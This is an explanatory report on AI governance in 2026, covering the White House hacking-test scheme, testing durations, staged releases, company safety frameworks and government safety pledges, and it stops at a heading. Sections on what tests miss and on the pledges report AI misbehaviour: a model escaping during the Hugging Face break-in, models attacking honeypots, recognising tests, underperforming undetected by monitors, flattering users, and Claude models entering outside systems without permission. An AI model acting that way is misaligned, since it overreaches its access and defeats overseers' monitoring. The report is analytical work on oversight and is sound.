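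Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, and the partners can use the model to strengthen critical systems before everyone else gets it.

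The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement and sets no consequence for a model that proves alarmingly good at hacking. Just Security, a legal forum, notes that the order also does not state what the 30 days are for, though press reports suggest that officials want time to find and fix vulnerabilities.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials finished designing the scheme by its August deadline. They have kept the text secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the scheme covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit only closed models, whose weights they keep private.

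People also disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. The administration did not approve a broad launch until July.

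The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the government may have had good reasons to restrict Mythos. It objects that officials can use this power in secret and without court review, and so could favour political allies or punish critics. Frazier and Rozenshtein support early government access but share the worry about improvised decisions. Before Trump signed the order, they wrote that without a settled process, officials would get access through private arrangements on terms that varied by case. Publishing the scheme would partly address both complaints.

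The government also may not have enough testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if the government spent 90 days testing each model, it would have about six under review at any time. If it spent 30 days, it would have about two, which is easier to manage but leaves less time to find problems.

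### How long testing lasts

Developers rarely publish how long they test a model, so some of the best-known figures come from journalists. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for later models, a change one tester called "reckless".

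OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. A spokesperson later pointed another reporter to the company's updated safety framework. The report compares one unusually long test with some of the shortest, so it does not show the average length. Still, automation alone seems unlikely to explain such a large cut, since the same people said that OpenAI was also putting fewer resources into testing.

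A *New York Times* report of September 2026 described a different problem. According to Duball's summary, it cited company emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint is partly that the tests themselves were unsafe, so longer testing with the same security would not have helped.

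Duball includes no response from OpenAI to this report. Earlier that month, the company wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But the agents in that test were running with reduced safeguards, so this statement addresses concerns about customers but not concerns about how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the incident to improve isolation and monitoring.

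The known periods measure different things, and only the first two are for a company's own safety tests.

| Date | Model or rule | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Six months of testing |
| By April 2025 | Later OpenAI models | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| May 2026 | Draft White House order | Up to 90 days of government access |
| June 2026 | Signed White House order | Up to 30 days of government access |
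| June to July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | About 12 days of limited release |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks of partial delay |

### An invented example of when to stop testing

An invented example illustrates how long testing should last. Suppose a finished model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm after release. Once released, the model brings 5 units of benefit a week. A flaw has an e^(−0.5t) chance of staying hidden after t weeks of testing, and the developer fixes it as soon as testers find it.

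Testing for t weeks loses 5t of benefit. The expected harm that remains is 0.05 × 1,000 × e^(−0.5t), or 50e^(−0.5t), so the total cost is

5t + 50e^(−0.5t)

Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces expected harm by more than the 5 units of benefit lost to the delay. The two are equal when 25e^(−0.5t) = 5, which gives t = 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2 weeks.

| Weeks of testing | Chance that a serious flaw remains | Benefit lost | Expected harm | Total cost |
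|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 3% | 5 | 30.3 | 35.3 |
| 3.2 | 1% | 16.1 | 10 | 26.1 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 40 | 0.9 | 40.9 |

The best plan still leaves a 1% chance of a serious flaw, because finding the last few flaws takes longer than it is worth.

Now suppose the developer gets all the benefit of release but counts only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on other people. At first, testing removes 25 units of expected harm a week, but the developer counts only 2.5 of them, less than the 5 it loses by waiting. It therefore does not test, and the total loss to everyone is 50 units instead of 26.1. A developer that counted half the harm would test for 1.8 weeks. In this example, a developer starts testing on its own only if it counts more than a fifth of the harm.

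Better tests can make a release both faster and safer. If testers found flaws twice as quickly, the best testing time would fall to 2.3 weeks and the remaining chance of a flaw to 0.5%. OpenAI's argument about automation is therefore reasonable in principle. But tests would have to find flaws about 26 times as fast for one week of testing to find as much as six months did before.

### What tests miss

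More testing time helps only with flaws that the tests can find. Suppose that in the invented example, 40% of serious flaws were of a kind the tests could never detect. The best testing time would then fall from 3.2 weeks to 2.2, because each week would reduce the risk by less, and the chance of a serious flaw at release would rise from 1% to 3%. However long the developer tested, that chance would not fall below 2%.

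Testers can miss a problem because they did not look for it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in 2025. Testers may also examine one agent at a time when the danger comes from many agents working together, as about 1,200 agents did before the Hugging Face attack. Tests can also contain mistakes. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected some of its published health scores because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly.

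A model can also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of just doing the task. OpenAI measures this by reading the chain of thought, so it can count only cases where the model writes this reasoning down.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which gave a model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at noticing traps. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

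Low scores on dangerous abilities are also less reassuring than they used to be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when Astra was told to underperform in tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so this does not show that Astra would hide its abilities on its own. It does mean that testers might believe a low score from a future model that had a reason to hide its abilities.

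Some dangers become visible only when many people use a model. Customers connect it to other software, give it tasks that no tester thought of, and keep looking for new jailbreaks.

### Releasing in order to learn

Developers often cite this limitation to argue for iterative deployment, releasing models early and in fairly small steps and using what they learn from each to improve the next. The alternative is to work in private for longer and release a much more capable model all at once. Its users and the people who defend against its misuse would have had no practice with anything similar.

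OpenAI's methods partly support this argument. The company builds some of its hardest safety tests from real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. It has strengthened its protections against hacking with every launch since February 2026, when it first released a model it rated "High" for hacking risk. It also based Astra's public monitoring on the system it first used with its own staff. Without this earlier use, OpenAI would have had less information for building these tests and safeguards.

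Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer first releases the model to a tenth of its customers for two weeks. If the model has a flaw that tests cannot find, those customers always reveal it, and it does a tenth of the harm it would do in a full release. The chance of such a flaw is 2%, so an immediate full release would bring 20 units of expected harm. The limited release cuts this to 2 units but delays 9 units of benefit, for a total loss of 11 units, so it is better than releasing to everyone at once.

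The calculation changes if a single customer can do all the damage, for instance by using the model to start an epidemic. If at least one of the early customers would do this, the limited release still carries the full 20 units of expected harm and also delays 9 units of benefit. The developer would learn about the flaw only after an irreversible disaster.

The main objection to iterative deployment is that a developer may see nothing wrong through many small steps and then cause irreversible harm with the next one. Learning from use also requires someone to notice the harm, and criminals have good reason to hide what they are doing.

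A developer can reduce these dangers by choosing its early users carefully. Vetted users are less likely to use the model to attack anyone, and the company can monitor a small group closely. But such a group may also reveal fewer of the model's problems. Fifty security teams testing a model's hacking ability, for example, will learn very little about how it treats a lonely teenager.

### From GPT-2 to limited access

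OpenAI carried out the best-known early staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated text. The company worried that people would use it to produce spam and false news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

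The nine months gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on ways of detecting machine-written text. But OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so it could halt later releases but not take back earlier ones. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the largest model, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of it. A staged release can therefore delay access only while outsiders are unable or unwilling to build something similar.

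In 2026 developers mostly staged their releases by limiting who could use a model or what they could do with it, without releasing the weights. Anthropic first gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April and announced in June that it would expand access to about 200, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. It later released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards removed and went only to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI offered Astra widely but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a few testers. In November Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

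| Model | What the developer limited at first | Could it withdraw access later? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The size of the published model | No |
| Mythos (2026) | The organisations that could use it | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | High-risk uses by the general public | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | All access outside a small group | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Its most advanced hacking abilities | Yes |

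Limited access gives defenders a head start on attackers, but it also benefits some organisations more than others. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that organisations outside the trusted group may be less prepared for new attacks, and that letting officials help choose the group gives them power over which companies benefit. Developers could easily choose large banks as partners and overlook small hospitals that run old software. The White House order does tell officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

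### Open weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to test the model more strictly, because the developer cannot count on the safeguards staying in place. Testers need to assess what the model could do after a skilled person had removed them all.

One response is to try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

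A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone with the weights could also retrain the model on cyberattack material. The method may work better for biological weapons, where a model needs specialised knowledge that is less useful for other tasks. Moonshot's choice still has some value, because it made the model somewhat worse at hacking for people who don't know how to retrain it.

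The White House tests would not have covered this model. Axios reports that the scheme does not restrict open models after their release, and that Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who follows AI policy, thinks it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese ones. Officials have considered other measures, such as trade restrictions or a warning against using Chinese models. These could lead fewer American companies to use the models but would do little to stop a criminal from downloading one.

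Some experts told Axios that leaving open models alone could help Chinese companies, which make many of the best ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks the administration is more afraid that a few American companies will control all the best closed models. Open weights reduce that danger, and they let independent researchers test a model without its developer's permission. But any serious flaw they find will remain in every copy people have already downloaded.

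Moonshot gave up control of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the launch. A developer can use a gap like this to watch how customers use the model and cancel publication if something goes wrong, although 12 days is much less time than OpenAI took with GPT-2.

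## Company safety frameworks and their promises to stop

Test results show a developer what a model can do, but someone still has to decide how to respond. Companies write safety frameworks to settle part of that decision before they have a finished model they are eager to sell.

### How an if-then promise works

In most frameworks, the developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer promises to hold the model back or, for the most serious dangers, to stop developing it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such framework that September.

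People can agree on a plan like this without agreeing on a forecast. An executive who doubts that AI will ever help anyone build a biological weapon loses nothing by promising to stop if it does. But a company can keep such a promise for years without giving anything up, so its record in those years is weak evidence of what it will do once a model crosses the threshold.

The developer also has to notice the danger in time, so Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It would act while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the threshold, so that a model that had just passed one test would not cross the threshold before the next. Anthropic dropped the margin in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support such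 precise predictions. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests for one danger were not designed to establish the margin. It had also finished a round of tests three days late and left out some basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Fewer companies promise to stop than promise to add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve promise safeguards on deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, while Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI do not. One of the eight, Anthropic, has since replaced its policy with a weaker promise.

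The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Most describe their thresholds in words, while xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a description, but a test becomes useless once every new model does well on it.

### From definition to decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a recent example of how a company applies a framework. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company watches for AI that could replace large teams of researchers or dramatically speed up their work. For now it assesses only AI research, partly because faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner.

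Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to do the work of all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost. Or Anthropic might observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

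Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk from automated research was very low. METR argued in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its response, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,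 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. METR's review was part of a broader assessment, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises. The assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because the threshold is near the middle of that range, measurement alone could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it.

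Anthropic announced its decision on 10 November in an amendment to its share prospectus. It based its determination that it met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view, which it said was uncertain, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

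Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores improve only after the research that produced the improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that it had once identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can do little to check a forecast. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other developers.

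The policy does not require Anthropic to stop at this point. The company plans to research stronger security, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test alignment thoroughly and develop better ways to find jailbreaks. It met the jailbreak goal in October, ahead of its January target, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

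Alongside these plans, the policy sets out a much stricter standard. A developer should make a strong argument that neither its own chief executive nor even attackers backed by a leading state could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it on its own. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having reached the threshold.

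### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's policy with the latest framework OpenAI has published in full and the Google DeepMind framework that METR surveyed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
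| What triggers action | Any of four thresholds | "High" or "Critical" ability | A "Critical Capability Level" |
| Internal use | Public risk analysis of the most dangerous internal models | Safeguards during development at Critical | Review of large-scale internal use for AI research abilities |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
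| Allowance for rivals | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, even though hacking was the danger that led it to restrict Mythos. OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from its framework in 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company thought other policies and society at large could deal with it better. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that, even with advance warning, society could not deal with the extreme powers of persuasion that OpenAI had defined as Critical in the framework's first version. Google DeepMind's framework still covers manipulation.

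Executives have the main say at all three companies. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally approve its risk reports. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. This is a useful check on the argument that companies are most tempted to make. But under the three companies' frameworks, nobody outside their own governance can forbid a release.

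### How the promise to stop changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's original promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

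The 2025 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate it.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, went much further by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for all developers. The company wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also now considers listing safeguards for future models in advance too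 rigid, and instead asks what a developer would have to argue to show that its models were safe.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its progress, and it reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong safety case or until it loses its lead.
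- If there is strong evidence that every rival at that level has a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay until it can.
- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic rewrote its policy with this situation in mind, which is also when a company would lose the most by stopping. Anthropic remains free to stop in any circumstances and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

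OpenAI's promise has changed too. Its first framework (OpenAI, 2023) allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop a model further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model with High abilities, and it must halt further development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

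The 2025 version also added a clause about rivals. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

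These conditions are stricter than the headlines suggested, and the clause applies only after a rival has released something. But OpenAI itself judges whether they have been met. If every careful company had such a clause and stayed only slightly safer than the worst developer, the worst developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

### Whether stopping alone would help

The case for dropping a one-sided promise is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a company prevents very little by withholding a similar model, because attackers can use the rival's. It is then reasonable to consider only the danger that the company's own model would add.

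Loss of control is different, because a rival's dangerous model does not make a company's own model any safer. Suppose two companies each have a model with an independent 5% chance of escaping and causing a disaster. The total chance of disaster is nearly 10%, and one company can cut it to 5% by stopping. Stopping would increase the total risk only if the company's absence nearly doubled the danger from its rival, for instance because it could no longer develop safety methods that the rival would have used. That is possible, but a company that makes this argument should explain why the effect would be so large.

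Stopping could also influence rivals. In Gan's simulation of three labs, one lab that slowed down alone achieved about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring.

Amodei argues that Anthropic reduces the danger by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

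The spread of safety frameworks is good evidence that companies copy each other. Eleven more developers had published one by December 2025, many of them after promising to do so in Seoul. GovAI notes that the frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But if other companies copy Anthropic's stronger promises, they may also weaken their own when it does.

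### Changing the promise as the threshold approaches

The main objection to all these frameworks is that a company can rewrite its promise just when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic did something like this on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The company argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to get around a model's refusals than to steal the model. That may be right, but the timing gives outsiders reason to be suspicious.

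Two revisions in 2026 are harder to criticise. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the automated research threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. This narrowed the threshold, but Anthropic still declared it met four months later. In August OpenAI began rewriting its framework after finding that Astra might be Critical for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the old rules, mostly from 2023, no longer suited its models.

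OpenAI paused work on Astra and put its largest training run on hold, rather than using the rewriting to escape the old rules. It also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which requires about 20% more computing. The pauses are the best evidence so far that a capability threshold can make a company stop, although the break-in at Hugging Face also put pressure on OpenAI to act.

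The break-in showed that an if-then promise can also fail when the company leaves its framework unchanged. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such a promise gives no protection when the developer misjudges whether its condition has been met. The promised safeguards can also fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters that were supposed to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

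A ban on revisions would make frameworks worse, because developers keep learning which tests and safeguards work. A company could instead apply looser terms only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could then correct its mistakes, but could not relax a rule to release a nearly finished model. Anthropic already publishes every change and needs its board's approval to make one, but a looser rule can still apply to the next launch.

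Some recent decisions to hold back, including Anthropic's pause on general releases, came from executives' judgement rather than a threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, and writes that it would stop building AI if it came to believe nobody could do so safely. A company that decides case by case can respond to dangers that no framework anticipated, but outsiders and rivals cannot predict when it will stop.

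OpenAI now wants developers to share the same thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the website ai-today.org, every company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building models beyond an agreed threshold. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. This would answer the complaint that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, but OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass the check.

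## Safety pledges made with governments

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but changing a promise is more awkward when rivals have signed the same text at a government's invitation. Since 2023, governments have arranged three main pledges of this kind with frontier developers.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Seven companies, later 16 | 16 organisations from six countries, later more | Six American companies |
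| Central promise | Test powerful new models and publish the results | Set limits on risk, and hold back any model that would exceed them | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| By when | Immediately | A published framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | No dates at first, then 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | The companies, with outside experts they choose | The companies, which must explain what part outsiders play, if any | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
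| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

If a pledge carries no penalty, a company that breaks it mainly risks embarrassment, so it matters a great deal whether anyone outside the company would notice.

### The eight promises of 2023

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to test new models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, prioritize research on harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

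Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see when a company releases a major model without a report, but nobody could show that a company had failed to "prioritize" research on bias.

Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a limit that experts at the think tank CNAS (2023) noted at the time. "Current" could plausibly mean July 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models, in which case the promises cover nearly every serious model that companies release today. It could also mean the day of release, in which case a company has to test a model only if it is more powerful than any other on the market.

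The testing promise also covers only major public releases, so it would not have required OpenAI to test the internal model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

President Biden called the commitments "a promising step" (Claims Journal, 2023). In its fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order in October 2023, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier models.

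The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The promises therefore still seem to apply. A company could argue that newer rules in California or Europe have replaced them, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether that argument is right.

### The Seoul promise to hold back

The Seoul pledge was more international, with seven of the first 16 signatories based outside the United States, including the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's text restates nearly all of the 2023 promises as current best practice and adds the safety frameworks that most large developers now have. It also covers more of a model's life, since companies must assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

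The most demanding commitment in the three pledges comes from Seoul, where companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

How strict this promise is depends on the thresholds, which each company sets with advice from its home government "as appropriate". For example, one company might promise to stop work if a model can help a novice make a known virus, and another only if a model can help a novice design a new one. If a model could help with a known virus but not a new one, the first company would have to stop, while the second could continue without breaking its promise.

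The Seoul promise makes no exception based on what rivals do, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since added such exceptions to their own frameworks. A 2025 comparison by METR found that four other signatories' frameworks had no conditions for halting development.

It is hard to say whether any of this breaks the pledge. The Seoul text allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company publishes its reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. Read strictly, Anthropic has withdrawn a promise that it made publicly to two governments. The wording better supports a looser reading, in which Anthropic followed the agreed procedure, but very little of the promise remains under that reading.

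### An accord drafted in a week

By September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supported making independent audits a legal requirement.

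Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea for the accord to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and his conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes what followed. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped to win their support. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped to shape the text. The executives agreed to it over lunch at the White House on 29 September, about a week after the dinner.

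Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, as the Associated Press noted in *Read the deal* (2026). The accord has no speed limit, no common testing body and no legal duty. Zuckerberg's views may partly explain these omissions, as may the short timetable. Dario Amodei, who wants to slow frontier AI development, and Zuckerberg, who does not, both had to accept the text within days, so it was unlikely to contain much that either strongly opposed.

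Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg signed, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Trump. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges, which still apply to them.

### Four layers of controls

The accord has two titles, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's text.

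Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for dangers involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It must also make sure its models do not break into computer systems or use them in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording to incidents at three of the signatories. One of them, Anthropic, had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment.

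An internal team then checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. Applying the method to AI adds to the earlier pledges, which gave company boards no specific role. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with rules that the company did not write, and the accord contains no such rules for AI. It asks the auditor to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends to check one in ten of its AI agents' actions and does so, an auditor could give it a clean report, even if one in ten is far too few.

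The accord also lacks the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. Companies must fix the problems they find, but they need not delay a release to do so. They do not promise to publish the auditors' reports, although the accord is meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Compliance is therefore harder to check than under the 2023 pledge, where anyone could notice a missing report.

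Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, several of the steps.

### What "morally binding" means

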